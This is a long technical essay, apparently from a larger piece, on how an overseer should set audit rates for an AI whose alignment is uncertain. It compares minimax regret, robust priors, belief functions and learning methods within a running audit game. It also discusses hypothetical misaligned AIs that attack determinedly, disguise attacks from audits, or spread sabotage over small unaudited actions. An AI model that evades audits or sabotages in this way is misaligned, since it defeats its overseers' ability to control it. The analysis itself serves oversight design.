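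When M is 100%, the overseer knows only the list of types, as in Hyafil and Boutilier's games, and it audits almost every action. The largest regret from full auditing is 1, and minimax regret lowers this by only 0.001 when M is 100% and by 0.1 when M is 1%. The improvement is larger when audits are expensive. If an audit costs 400 and M is 100%, the overseer audits 60% of actions and its regret is at most 240, compared with 400 for full auditing.

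The guarantee fails if M is too low. An overseer that sets M at 1% when m is 5% has an expected loss of 5.9 and a regret of 4.9. The overseer still relies on a probability estimate, although an upper limit is easier to defend than an exact figure.

The table also shows when a better estimate is worth getting. Nguyen and colleagues consider a defender that can pay experts to narrow the ranges for an attacker's payoffs, and warn that reducing uncertainty for its own sake often fails to reduce the largest regret. In the audit game, evidence that lowers M from 100% to 10% reduces the largest regret by only 0.009, while evidence that lowers M from 1% to 0.2% reduces it by 0.4. An overseer that can show m is below 0.1% can stop auditing determined AIs with no regret.

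One drawback of minimax regret is that the overseer's choice can depend on options it never uses. When an audit costs 400, the overseer audits 60% of actions. Suppose it could also put the AI in a restricted mode, with a loss of 500 if the AI is aligned and 300 if it is determined. The best achievable loss against a determined AI falls from 400 to 300, so the regret of every audit rate against that type rises by 100. Equating the regrets now gives an audit rate of 70%, with a largest regret of 280. The overseer doesn't use the restricted mode, because its largest regret is 500, but having the option still changes the audit rate. Minimising the largest loss avoids this problem, because a rejected option has no effect on the losses from the others.

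### Ambiguous evidence

An overseer may know more than which types are possible, but not enough to give each one a probability. *An Ambiguity Aversion Framework of Security Games Under Ambiguities* (Ma, Luo and Liu, 2013) applies minimax regret to security games with this kind of information, where payoffs may be missing, inaccurate or ambiguous. It represents the information with Dempster–Shafer theory, in which evidence can support a set of possibilities without dividing its support among them. For example, a report might support the claim that an attacker's gain is either moderate or large, without favouring either.

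Ma, Luo and Liu study ambiguous payoffs, but the same idea works for types. Suppose the overseer's evidence gives 99% support to "aligned" and 1% to "aligned or determined". The last 1% could divide between the two types in any way, so m could be anywhere from 0 to 1%. This is the case just solved with M at 1%, and the overseer audits 90% of actions. If the overseer is completely ignorant, all the support goes to the whole list of types, so M is 100% and the overseer audits 99.9% of actions.

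The framework includes two methods for reducing the influence of complete ignorance, which an overseer might want when audits are expensive. If an audit costs 400, an overseer with no evidence about the AI's type audits 60% of actions, at an average cost of 240 per action, only because nothing has ruled out the determined type. But any method that lowers this cost has to treat some possibilities as less important without evidence that they are less likely.

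### Capping the worst loss

Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, proposed a compromise, which they called a restricted Bayes solution, that uses a prior but limits the damage if the prior is wrong. The decision maker first finds the minimax risk, the smallest achievable value of the largest expected loss. They then consider only policies whose largest expected loss exceeds the minimax risk by no more than a chosen amount, and pick the one with the lowest average loss under their best guess at the prior.

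In the running example the minimax risk is 1, the loss from full auditing. Suppose the overseer accepts a loss of up to 100 against the worst type. The loss against a determined AI is 1,000 − 999x, so x must be at least 900/999, or about 0.90. The table shows what different caps do if the overseer believes that m is 0.05% and that d, the share of deterrable AIs, is 1%:

| Cap on the worst type's loss | Audit rate | Expected loss if the prior is right | Expected loss if m is really 1% |
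|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 0.901 | 0.950 | 1.89 |
| 10 | 0.991 | 0.995 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A cap of 100 adds 0.2 to the expected loss if the prior is right, but it lowers the loss against a determined AI from 500.5 to 100. If one system in a hundred turns out to be determined, the cap reduces the overseer's loss by about 3.6 per action.

The cap looks less attractive when compared with full auditing. An overseer that allows a worst loss of 100 instead of 1 saves only 0.05 per action under its own prior. In general, capping the worst loss at a tenth of the damage from an attack lets the overseer skip about a tenth of its audits. When audits use as few resources as they do here, the overseer has little reason to skip any. The saving matters more if audits use a scarce resource, such as human experts' time.

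Hodges and Lehmann's theory adapts work by Abraham Wald, who showed that, under suitable conditions, a minimax policy is also the best under some "least favourable" prior. Similarly, a restricted Bayes policy is the best under a mixture of the decision maker's own prior and one concentrated on the types against which the policy's loss reaches the cap.

For the audit game the argument is as follows. Let q be the believed prior, and suppose that some policy x* has a loss of exactly 100 against the determined type. Suppose also that, for some weight λ between 0 and 1, x* minimises

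(1 − λ) · (expected loss under q) + λ · (loss against the determined type).

Any other policy that respects the cap loses at most 100 against the determined type, so its second term is no larger than that of x*. Since its total can't be lower than that of x*, its expected loss under q can't be lower either. So x* is the best policy under q among those that respect the cap.

In the example, λ is about 0.05%. Mixing in that much extra weight on the determined type raises m from 0.05% to 0.1%, where all audit rates from 0.5 to 1 have the same expected loss. One of these tied rates, 0.901, meets the cap exactly.

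The compromise also has a weakness, at least in this game, because no prior makes 0.901 the only best policy. The best rate jumps from 0.5 to 1 as m passes 0.1%. An overseer that chooses 0.901 therefore needs a reason for the cap itself, such as a limit on the harm its organisation is willing to risk. Hodges and Lehmann's theory shows how to use a cap, but the decision maker must choose its size.

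The cap also limits only the average loss. An average loss of 100 against a determined AI means roughly a 10% chance that an attack gets through and does 1,000 in damage. If the damage is irreversible, the overseer may well consider this risk worse than a certain loss of 100.

The cap also doesn't help an overseer whose prior is too pessimistic. If the overseer believes m is 1% when it is really 0.05%, its Bayesian policy is full auditing, which already satisfies any cap it could set. With d at 1%, the overseer loses 1 per action, whereas half auditing would have lost 0.75. The extra loss is small here but would be large if audits were expensive.

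### How the list of types replaces the prior

A worst-case policy protects only against the worst type on the overseer's list. Suppose an overseer lists only the aligned and deterrable types. Its worst-case policy is to audit half of all actions, which has a loss of 0.5 against either type. But if the AI is actually the determined type, the loss is 500.5. The overseer has made the same mistake as a Bayesian who gives the determined type a probability of zero.

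Hyafil and Boutilier call the set of types that players consider possible a "strict prior", and distinguish it from the larger set of types that the game's structure allows. An overseer with a strict prior still has to judge which types are plausible enough to include. This judgement is cruder than a Bayesian's, because a type with a one-in-a-million chance counts as much as a type with a one-in-two chance, and a type left out doesn't count at all.

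The guarantee from full auditing answers part of this objection, because it doesn't depend on anyone having listed the AI's motives. It requires only that the overseer audits every harmful action and that an audit always stops an attack. The loss would be 1 whether the AI had a threshold of 0.8, attacked at random, or had goals that nobody has thought of. Auditing 90% of actions similarly guarantees a loss of at most 100.9 against any AI that can do harm only through those actions. The overseer can therefore replace a list of motives with a list of the ways an AI could cause harm, which may be easier to check.

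That list can be incomplete too. Suppose some AIs can disguise their attacks so well that an audit misses 1% of them. Full auditing still minimizes the worst-case loss, but that loss rises from 1 to 11.

Accounting for a type that avoids the audits entirely can lower the audit rate of the worst-case policy. The AI that spreads its sabotage over many small, unaudited actions is such a type. If K is the resulting loss for each high-stakes action, the total loss against this type is x + K, which audits can only increase. The loss against the determined type is still 1,000 − 999x. The larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, at x = 1 − K/1,000, so the worst-case policy is to audit half of all high-stakes actions if K is 500 and none if K is 1,000.

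With K at 1,000, running no audits instead of full audits lowers the loss against the saboteur by 1 and raises the loss against a determined AI by 999. The worst-case policy still runs no audits because it minimizes only the largest loss, and the saboteur causes the largest loss at every audit rate above zero. The defender in Nguyen and colleagues' example made a similar mistake by putting all its resources into a target where guarding made little difference.

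Minimax regret avoids this result. No policy can prevent the saboteur's damage, so the regret against it is x, the same as against an aligned AI. An overseer that knows only the list of types still audits 99.9% of actions. However, low regret doesn't mean the overseer is safe. If K is 1,000, it loses about 1,001 per action against the saboteur while its regret is less than 1.

With K at 500, the minimax risk is 500.5, so no audit rate can meet the restricted Bayes rule's cap of 100. The overseer has to raise the cap, find a way to monitor the small actions, or decide that the saboteur is too unlikely to include on the list.

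## Hedge against a set of priors

A worst-case policy ignores how likely each type is, while a Bayesian policy depends on one exact set of probabilities. An overseer that hedges takes a middle course. It puts every prior it finds credible into its ambiguity set, D, and chooses a distributionally robust policy, which is a policy x that minimises

the largest value, over all priors p in D, of Σ p(θ) ℓ(x, θ),

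where ℓ(x, θ) is the expected loss from policy x against type θ. If D contains the true distribution, the overseer's expected loss can't exceed this minimum. If it doesn't, the overseer has no guarantee.

The two earlier positions correspond to the extreme choices of D. If D contains only the overseer's best guess, the robust policy is the Bayesian one. If D contains every prior over the listed types, the worst prior puts all its weight on the most harmful type, so the robust policy is the worst-case-over-types policy.

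Suppose the overseer's best guess is that 0.05% of AIs are determined (m) and 1% are deterrable (d). If it finds values of m up to 0.08% credible, the worst expected loss is 0.9 from auditing half and 1 from auditing everything, so it audits half. If it finds values of m up to 0.2% credible, the worst expected loss from auditing half rises to 1.5, so it audits everything.

In this game, hedging leads to the same choice as a single, more pessimistic prior, because the determined type does at least as much harm as any other at every audit rate. That isn't true of every game. If we add the AI that spreads its sabotage over many small actions, the most harmful type depends on the audit rate, and so does the worst prior.

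### Computing a robust commitment

Ananthanarayanan and Kroer applied this idea to Stackelberg games, and knew of no earlier work on computing such commitments. A type in their model is a payoff function for the follower. The leader commits to a randomised policy, and the model then assumes whichever distribution over payoff functions in the ambiguity set is worst for the leader. A follower drawn from this distribution plays the response that is best for itself, not the one that most hurts the leader, and breaks ties in the leader's favour.

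They first prove that a best policy exists, which isn't obvious because the leader's payoff can jump where a follower changes its response. If a response is worse than a follower's best one under some policy, it stays worse under every policy close enough to that one. A very small change of policy can therefore remove a response that is good for the leader but can't add a better one, so the leader's payoff can fall suddenly as it moves away from a policy but can't rise suddenly. This property, called upper semicontinuity, is preserved when averaging over followers and when taking the worst distribution. A function with this property always reaches its maximum on a closed and bounded set, such as the leader's set of policies. The result also shows that robust commitments exist in games with several moves, which earlier work had left open.

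In the audit game, the jump is at an audit rate of 0.5, and the proof relies on the deterrable type behaving at exactly that rate. Ananthanarayanan and Kroer suggest that robust policies should depend less on how followers break ties. This is true only if the ambiguity set contains followers with slightly different payoffs. If the set varies only m and d, the overseer can still end up auditing at exactly 0.5.

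If the list of types is finite, the leader could go through every combination of best responses, find the best policy that produces each one, and pick the best of these policies. The audit game has three types of AI with two actions each, which makes eight combinations. Only two can occur, because the aligned type never attacks and the determined type always does. One occurs at audit rates below 0.5 and the other at 0.5 or above.

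The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of types, so Ananthanarayanan and Kroer use a mixed-integer program instead. For each type and action, a 0–1 variable records whether the type chooses that action. Linear constraints ensure that each type chooses exactly one action and that no other action would give it a higher payoff. Further constraints link the leader's payoff to those choices. The program maximises the leader's average payoff under the worst distribution in the set. The difficulty of this last step depends on the shape of the set.

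If infinitely many payoff functions are possible, the set contains every distribution within a chosen Wasserstein distance of a nominal one, such as the distribution of payoff functions that the leader has observed. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least effort needed to turn one into the other by moving probability between payoff functions, where moving it further takes more effort.

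A duality theorem reduces the search for the worst distribution to a search over one number, λ, the penalty on distance. For each nominal follower, the worst replacement minimises the leader's payoff plus λ times a power of the replacement's distance from that follower. The algorithm starts with the nominal followers, computes a policy, and finds the replacement that most undermines it. It adds that replacement to the list of followers and repeats until no new replacement makes a difference.

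The tests used an inspection game in which an inspector and an inspectee each choose a few items from a set of seven, and the inspectee gains if the two choices don't overlap. Adding inspector actions slowed the algorithm only slightly, and adding inspectee actions slowed it moderately. Adding nominal followers increased the running time exponentially, although the tests used only two to six. In separate tests with finite lists of types, checking every combination soon reached the 1,000-second limit, while the mixed-integer program could handle more than 60 types if each player had four actions.

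All these tests measure running time, and a Bayesian program included for comparison ran much faster than the robust one. No test measured how much the robust policy would gain if followers were drawn from a distribution other than the nominal one. The paper therefore shows that hedged commitments exist and that computers can find them in medium-sized games, but not how much protection they give.

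### How large a set changes the policy

The overseer also has to choose the shape of the ambiguity set. Perhaps the simplest is a contamination set, which goes back to the statistician Peter Huber's work in 1964. It contains every prior of the form (1 − ε)q + εr, where q is the overseer's best guess and r can be any distribution at all. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, give its worst expected loss as

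(1 − ε) · (average loss under q) + ε · (largest loss against any type).

The contamination rule is therefore a weighted average of the Bayesian and worst-case objectives. The restricted Bayes argument used the same kind of average, with λ in place of ε.

A total variation set contains every prior within distance ε of q. The worst prior in the set is q with some probability moved from the mildest outcome to the worst one, as *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) shows for small sets.

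In a third rule, the overseer minimises conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction α of outcomes. This amounts to letting each type's probability rise to as much as 1/α times its original value.

A Kullback–Leibler set contains every prior p for which Σ p(θ) ln(p(θ)/q(θ)) is at most some radius r. The sum is zero when p equals q and grows as p differs more from q.

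In the audit game, each of these sets leads to full auditing once it lets m exceed 0.1%. With a best guess of 0.05% for m and 1% for d, that happens at these sizes:

| Set | Largest m it allows | Size at which the overseer switches to full auditing |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | 0.05% · (1 − ε) + ε | ε of about 0.05% |
| Total variation | 0.05% + ε | ε of 0.05% |
| CVaR | 0.05% / α | α below one half |
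| Kullback–Leibler | The m at which the sum reaches r | r of about 0.00019 |

The numbers in the last column are on different scales, so an overseer can't compare sets by their radius alone. A Kullback–Leibler radius of 0.01 is about 50 times the radius needed for the switch, and it lets m rise to about 0.62%, twelve times the best guess. A contamination level of 1% lets m rise to about 1.05%.

When audits are cheap, even slight doubt about the prior justifies auditing every action. If each audit costs 400, the worst-case policy still audits every action, but an overseer with a contamination set audits nothing until ε reaches about 39% and audits everything only above about 40%. Hedging therefore meets the main objection to the worst-case rule, which is that it lets a very unlikely type decide the policy no matter how much audits cost.

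### Types that the prior leaves out

If the overseer's prior gives the determined type a probability of zero, a Kullback–Leibler set can't correct the mistake, however large its radius. The divergence is infinite when q(θ) is zero and p(θ) isn't, so every prior in the set also gives the type zero. Rahimian and Mehrotra's review *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) cites the result that such a set can suppress scenarios but can't introduce new ones, whereas a total variation set can do both. CVaR can't correct the mistake either, because it caps each type's probability at a multiple of the overseer's, which here is zero.

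A contamination or total variation set with ε at 1% lets the omitted type have a probability of 1%, which is enough for full auditing. But most of the literature uses a restricted total variation set, which excludes any type with zero probability under the nominal distribution, as Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) note in another survey titled *Distributionally Robust Optimization*.

They also describe swapping p and q in the Kullback–Leibler formula, which gives a likelihood set that can add new types but can't remove old ones completely. In the audit game, a radius of r under the swapped formula lets an omitted type have a probability of up to 1 − e^(−r). When r is 0.01, this is about 1%, whereas the original formula keeps the probability at zero.

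Adding a type in this way still requires some idea of the harm it could do. A contamination set requires less information than the others because its formula uses only the largest loss that any type could cause under each policy. An overseer can get this figure from its list of possible harms.

If the damage has no known limit, the worst-case expected loss is infinite for any ε above zero. Chen, Berrett and colleagues address this by using data to find a bounded "bulk" region that contains most of the probability. They allow contamination only inside that region and bound the rest separately by assuming how heavy the tail is. The method did well in tests on inventory planning, house prices and text classification when the test data differed from the training data. But those tasks had plenty of data and no strategic opponent. An overseer of AI is mainly concerned with the rare, extreme cases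 outside the bulk, and may have no data on them.

### Similar types

Unlike the other sets, a Wasserstein set takes into account how similar the types are, which is partly why Ananthanarayanan and Kroer prefer it.

To apply it to the audit game, we can place the types on one scale by the audit rate at which each stops being a threat. The aligned type is at 0, the deterrable type at 0.5 and the determined type at 1. The distance between two types is the difference between these numbers. If the overseer audits at a rate x above 0.5, the cheapest way for the worst prior to add attackers is to move some deterrable AIs' thresholds just above x. Each unit of probability it moves uses up x − 0.5 of the radius. With a small radius w, the worst expected loss is therefore

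x + 1,000(1 − x) · (0.0005 + w/(x − 0.5)).

This is smallest at x = 0.5 + √(1,000w), for w up to 0.00025. With w at 0.00001, the overseer audits 60% of actions and its expected loss is at most 0.84. With w at 0.00004 it audits 70%, and with w at 0.00025 it audits every action.

The Wasserstein set thus removes the jump from half to full auditing and, like a broad prior over thresholds, gives the overseer a safety margin above 0.5.

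The protection depends on the choice of distance. A radius of 0.00001 covers an error of 0.001 in every deterrable AI's threshold, or an error of 0.1 for one in a hundred of them. But it lets the share of determined AIs rise by only 0.002 percentage points, because moving a deterrable AI to 1 uses up much more of the radius. An overseer worried about determined AIs would get little help from this set. If the overseer instead set the distance between every pair of types to 1, the Wasserstein set would become a total variation set, and the jump at 0.05% would return.

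Ananthanarayanan and Kroer measure distance between payoff functions. For AI, someone must likewise decide whether a system that would attack only if nobody watched is close to one that would attack even when watched.

### Belief functions

Some evidence about types doesn't fit a set of priors within some radius of a best guess. For example, a test might show that an AI is misaligned without showing whether audits would deter it. Dempster–Shafer belief functions, which Ma, Luo and Liu used for ambiguous payoffs, can represent such evidence.

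The Belief in a claim is the total weight of the evidence that implies it, and its Plausibility is the total weight of the evidence that doesn't contradict it. Suppose the overseer gives 99% of the weight to "aligned" and 1% to "deterrable or determined". Its Belief that the AI is determined is 0, and the Plausibility is 1%. The overseer finds a policy's worst expected loss by multiplying each weight by the largest loss in the corresponding set and adding the results. Half auditing gives 0.99 · 0.5 + 0.01 · 500.5, or 5.5, while full auditing gives 1.

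A contamination set is a special case, which gives a weight of (1 − ε)q(θ) to each single type and the remaining ε to the whole list. Chen, Berrett and colleagues note that ε can be read as the probability that the source of information is unreliable. On this reading, the overseer in the original example could justify half auditing only if it considered its source at least 99.95% reliable.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends belief functions for discussing AI catastrophes. It argues that a single probability mixes up randomness and ignorance. Its example is a six-sided die with three sides hidden. Of the visible sides, one has a star and two are blank. The Belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, because only one side is known to have one. The Plausibility is 4/6, because the hidden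 sides might all have stars too. Someone who judged only by the visible sides would say 1/3.

Lohn proposes asking experts for three numbers that add up to one: their certainty that a catastrophe will happen, their certainty that it won't, and their ignorance. An expert who gives a probability of 25% might mean 0.25, 0.75 and 0, or might mean 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, since the first two numbers are in a ratio of one to three in both cases. The Plausibility, which is the first number plus the third, is 25% in the first case and 99.7% in the second.

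This difference could change an overseer's policy. Suppose the 25% is an estimate of m in the game with only aligned and determined AIs, and an audit costs 400. On the first reading, the expected loss without audits is 250, so the overseer audits nothing. On the second, the worst expected loss without audits is 997, so an overseer that hedges against every value up to the Plausibility audits everything.

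Lohn also applies the three numbers to a disagreement between forecasters. In one study, a "concerned" group put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 25%, while a group of skeptics put it at 0.1%. Mathematically, both groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, and differ only in how strong they consider the evidence against it. The study didn't include the questions that would show whether they do.

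For a single body of evidence, as in the examples above, an analyst can treat Belief and Plausibility as the lower and upper limits of a probability, which turns the belief function into an ambiguity set. Lohn warns that this can fail after the analyst combines conflicting evidence.

In one of the brief's examples, two experts assign 15% and 20% to catastrophe, and each assigns the rest to no catastrophe. Dempster's rule, which discards the conflict between them and rescales what remains, gives a Belief and a Plausibility of 4.2%. Yager's rule, which treats the conflict as ignorance, gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%.

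The range from Dempster's rule therefore excludes both experts' own figures. If these figures were estimates of m and an audit cost 100, either one alone would justify full auditing, but the combined range would justify none. Dempster's rule gives this result because it treats the two opinions as independent evidence, each mostly against catastrophe. Experts who have read the same papers aren't independent, and for them Lohn suggests a form of averaging instead. An overseer that wants a guarantee should check that its final set still contains every prior it finds credible.

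### Choosing the radius

An overseer that couldn't choose a prior now has to choose a radius, which may be no easier. *Learning Against Distributional Uncertainty* (Wang, Wang and Honorio, 2023) lists both as hard to specify in practice. If the radius is too small, the set may miss the true distribution, in which case the guarantee fails. If it is too large, the policy is too cautious and the bound on its loss is too loose to be useful. The paper's method averages the worst-case loss with the loss under the observed data, but the user then has to choose a weight as well.

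The objection matters less when almost any reasonable radius gives the same answer. In the original example, every contamination level above 0.05% leads to full auditing, so an overseer needn't choose between 1% and 10%. If an audit costs 400, both levels lead to no audits. The radius matters most when the audit cost is between these two cases. If an audit costs 20, the switch from half to full auditing comes at about 2%, so an overseer that can't decide between 1% and 5% doesn't know which policy to use.

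With enough data, the overseer can set the radius statistically. Suppose it examined a random sample of n systems, learned each one's type for certain, and found that none was determined. It could then keep every value of m for which this result had at least a 5% chance, meaning every m with (1 − m)^n of at least 0.05. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann describe this kind of set, called a likelihood set. Ruling out all values of m above 0.1% would take at least 2,995 systems. With a more general inequality, which Chen, Berrett and colleagues use to calibrate their bulk region, the overseer would need about 7.4 million systems to estimate m to within 0.05 percentage points with 95% confidence.

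The choice of set matters here too. In *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) point out that Kullback–Leibler sets around observed data typically fail to contain the true distribution at any chosen confidence level. For example, if the sample contains no determined AIs, every distribution in such a set gives them zero probability. They use Wasserstein sets instead and prove performance guarantees on new data. But all these methods need a sample of known types, and developers can't yet verify a system's type.

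Without such data, the overseer could base the radius on how much experts disagree. If their estimates of m ranged from 0.01% to 2%, it could prepare for every value in that range. This approach is easy to explain and uses information that an average would hide. However, if the experts all rely on the same mistaken argument, their estimates may agree closely and still be far from the truth.

A third approach starts from the loss the overseer is willing to accept. The review by Rahimian and Mehrotra describes soft robust optimisation, which minimises the expected cost under the nominal distribution while limiting the worst expected cost over a nested family of ambiguity sets. Suppose the overseer requires its expected loss to stay below 5 at a contamination level of 5%. It then has to audit about 92% of actions, and its expected loss is 0.96 if its best guess is right. The restricted Bayes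 rule instead limits the loss against the worst type, however unlikely that type is.

The overseer can also set a limit on expected loss and calculate the largest error in its prior that keeps the loss within that limit. *Worst-case sensitivity* (2020) measures how quickly a policy's worst expected loss grows as its ambiguity set expands. For contamination, this rate is the largest loss minus the average loss. It is 499.75 for half auditing and zero for full auditing, because full auditing has the same loss against every type. Half auditing starts at an expected loss of 0.75, so its worst expected loss stays within a limit of 5 up to a contamination level of about 0.85%.

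This is probably the most useful of the three approaches for a type that nobody has observed. The overseer only has to judge whether there is more than a 0.85% chance that the source of its estimate is worthless, not how wrong its prior is. This is still a judgement about probability, but a coarser one than a full prior. Setting the budget also requires deciding how much loss to accept, which no data on types can settle.

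### Doubt about the prior and aversion to risk

An overseer might also audit more because it dislikes risk, even if it knew the exact distribution of types. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (Sinha, 2026) distinguishes this from doubt about the prior. In its model, the players know the distribution of outcomes but choose their strategies before chance decides the actual outcome. Each player values a random reward according to its own attitude to risk.

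The mathematics is very similar. A player with a convex risk measure acts as if an opponent could change the probabilities but had to pay a penalty for doing so. In the main example, entropic utility, the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler sum divided by a number θ, which is larger for players who dislike risk more. For the overseer, this means minimising

(1/θ) · ln Σ q(θ′) e^(θ · ℓ(x, θ′)),

where θ′ now stands for the AI's type.

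Suppose the overseer knows that m is exactly 0.05% and d is exactly 1%. A risk-neutral overseer audits half of actions. One with entropic utility audits about 65% when θ is 0.002 and about 90% when θ is 0.007. Its audit rate rises gradually with θ because each extra audit reduces the possible loss, and so reduces how far the imaginary opponent would change the probabilities. A Kullback–Leibler set of fixed radius allows the same increase in m however large the possible loss is, so the audit rate jumps instead.

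The two overseers would react differently to learning that m really was 0.05%. The one that audited every action because it doubted its prior could return to auditing half and save 0.25 per action. The risk-averse overseer with θ at 0.007 would learn nothing new and would go on auditing 90%. A developer that wants to justify extra audits should therefore say whether its reason is doubt about its prior or aversion to risk. This is especially important with CVaR, because the same formula can describe an overseer that doubts its prior or one that trusts it but cares mainly about the worst outcomes.

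Sinha also allows the follower to be risk-averse. Under certain conditions, a follower with entropic utility has a single best response that changes continuously with the leader's policy, which would remove the danger of ties. CVaR doesn't ensure this, and if the follower uses it, the leader may be unable to induce the response it wants, even approximately. The audit game doesn't meet the conditions for entropic utility. Sinha's model averages over the leader's randomisation before applying the follower's attitude to risk, so the deterrable AI faces no remaining uncertainty about its payoff and still switches abruptly between attacking and behaving at 0.5.

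The paper includes a test on new data, which Ananthanarayanan and Kroer's experiments lack. The test uses 1,592 location records from elephants' GPS collars in Lobéké National Park to plan patrols against poachers. Sinha computed policies from the earliest 70% of the records and tested them on the rest, letting the simulated poacher adapt to the later data. Policies that took risk into account did essentially no worse than risk-neutral ones by the defender's own measure of risk. They did noticeably better mainly when each patrol could cover only one area and the poacher was strongly averse to risk. The gains were close to zero when patrols could visit several areas.

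## Learn the distribution of types

An overseer that hedges still has to choose its set of priors before it sees any data. The fourth position is to replace the doubtful prior with a distribution learned from data. Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2018) argue in *Learning to Play Stackelberg Security Games* that the best strategy for an inaccurate model of the game will also be flawed. A defender that faces attackers repeatedly can correct the model as it goes.

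### Regret over many rounds

In learning models, the game repeats for T rounds. Each round has a new follower, whose type is drawn from an unknown distribution, and the leader chooses its next policy based on what it has seen so far.

Bollini and colleagues judge a learning algorithm by its Stackelberg regret. Let ℓ(x) be the expected loss from policy x under the true distribution, and x* the policy that makes this loss smallest. The regret over T rounds is the average value of

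ℓ(x₁) + ℓ(x₂) + … + ℓ(x_T) − T · ℓ(x*).

An algorithm is "no-regret" if this total grows more slowly than T, so the regret per round shrinks towards zero. The leader may still lose a lot while learning.

How fast the leader can learn depends on what it sees after each round. Under type feedback, it sees which type it faced, while under action feedback it sees only what the follower did. In the audit game, an attack at an audit rate of 0.6 can come only from the determined type, but an attack at 0.4 could come from either misaligned type.

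If the overseer knows how each type responds, it can learn the distribution of types from action feedback alone. It can audit at 0.4 for a while, where the share of AIs that attack estimates m + d, and then at 0.6, where that share estimates m alone. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Personnat, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that a leader who knows every type's payoffs, but not how common the types are, can limit the growth of its regret to roughly the square root of T under either kind of feedback.

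### Unknown payoffs

Bollini and colleagues drop the assumption that the leader knows the payoffs, and prove that action feedback is then no longer enough. If each of the follower's payoffs takes b bits to write down, then for any learning algorithm there is a game with few actions and types in which the regret and the number of rounds are both of order 2^(2b). With 32-bit payoffs, that is 2^64, or about 18 billion billion.

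The proof constructs about 2^(2b) games, each with its own small region of policies in which every type takes the one action that benefits the leader. The regions don't overlap, and outside them the leader sees the same thing in every game, so it can only try one region after another.

This is a worst case, and the audit game is much easier. Raising the audit rate never provokes one of the listed types into attacking, so the overseer can measure how often AIs attack at a few dozen audit rates and estimate well how often they attack across the whole range. An overseer that had to divide its effort among many kinds of check could not rely on this pattern.

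Under type feedback, an algorithm by Bollini and colleagues has regret that grows roughly as √T, even though the leader starts out knowing nothing about the types. The algorithm runs in epochs of three steps each and halves the precision ε from one epoch to the next.

The first step, Find-Types, plays any policy still under consideration for about 1/ε² rounds and counts how often each type appears. These counts estimate each type's share to within ε. The algorithm keeps the types whose estimated share is at least 2ε and sets the others aside for now.

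Find-Partition then determines how each newly kept type responds to different policies. To find one response, the leader has to repeat a policy until that type appears, which takes about 1/ε rounds for a type with a share of ε. The algorithm sets rare types aside because learning their responses would take too long.

Finally, Prune uses the estimated shares and responses to discard policies that are clearly worse than the best one. Each remaining policy has a regret per round at most proportional to ε, so an epoch of about 1/ε² rounds adds regret on the order of 1/ε. The last epoch dominates the total. It can't last longer than T rounds, so 1/ε, and therefore total regret, is at most on the order of √T. Personnat and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate, even when the leader knows the payoffs.

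Ignoring rare types has little effect on the leader's average payoff in this model because all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. A type that the algorithm ignores has a share of at most 3ε, so it can change that average by at most 3ε. The audit game fits this scale if we divide its losses by 1,000, but an audit then lowers the payoff by only 0.001, so a determined type with a share of 0.1% justifies full auditing. The algorithm is sure to detect that type only when ε is about 0.033% or less. At that precision, with three types and a 5% chance of error, Find-Types alone takes about 21 million rounds.

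The regret bound gives a similar figure. Its main term is k²√T for k types and T rounds, which is 9,000√T in the audit game's units. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on regret per round falls below 1 only after 81 million rounds, while full auditing has a regret of at most 1 per round from the start. Learning helps most when audits are expensive. If an audit costs 400, full auditing can have a regret of up to 400 per round, and the learning bound falls below that after about 500 rounds.

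It also depends on type feedback, which overseers of AI mostly lack. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that nobody can measure an advanced AI's alignment directly, because it isn't safe to test the AI in situations where it could do serious harm. Researchers have to use proxies, such as honesty tests, and judge how much these reveal about the AI's behaviour elsewhere.

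### Types that arrive in any order

The √T results also assume that every round draws from the same distribution. Developers change their training methods, so next year's systems may have a different mix of types from this year's.

*Commitment Without Regrets* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2015) assumes no distribution over attacker types. An adversary chooses the whole sequence of attackers in advance, and the defender's regret is how much worse it does than the best single policy for that sequence. Over T rounds, the regret grows roughly as √T if the defender sees each attacker's type, and as T^(2/3) if it sees only which target was attacked.

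In exchange, the defender has to know the list of possible types and their payoffs. If the list is unrestricted, Balcan and colleagues prove that the regret can be at least T/2, so it keeps growing in proportion to the number of rounds, T. In their construction, each attacker does no harm if the defender's policy is within a certain range. Each new range is half of the previous one, and the defender can't tell which half. It guesses wrong half the time, although a single fixed policy would have been inside every range. An overseer whose list leaves out a type has no guarantee here, just as it had none under a worst-case policy.

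Frequent policy changes are also a problem, because commitment works only if the AI can find out what the policy is. Balcan and colleagues point out that one standard learning algorithm keeps the same policy for about √T rounds on average, which gives attackers time to observe it.

### The rule of three

Even with perfect type feedback, rare types take a long time to rule out. If none of n independently drawn systems is determined, the largest share m that still gives this result a 5% chance is

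1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, as a reminder that a series of operations without a certain complication doesn't show that the risk is zero.

An upper limit of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 clean draws. In general, the limit has to fall to the threshold c/L, which takes about 3L/c draws. If an attack caused 1,000,000 in damage, the overseer would need 3 million draws. If the damage were 1,000 but an audit cost 400, six draws would be enough.

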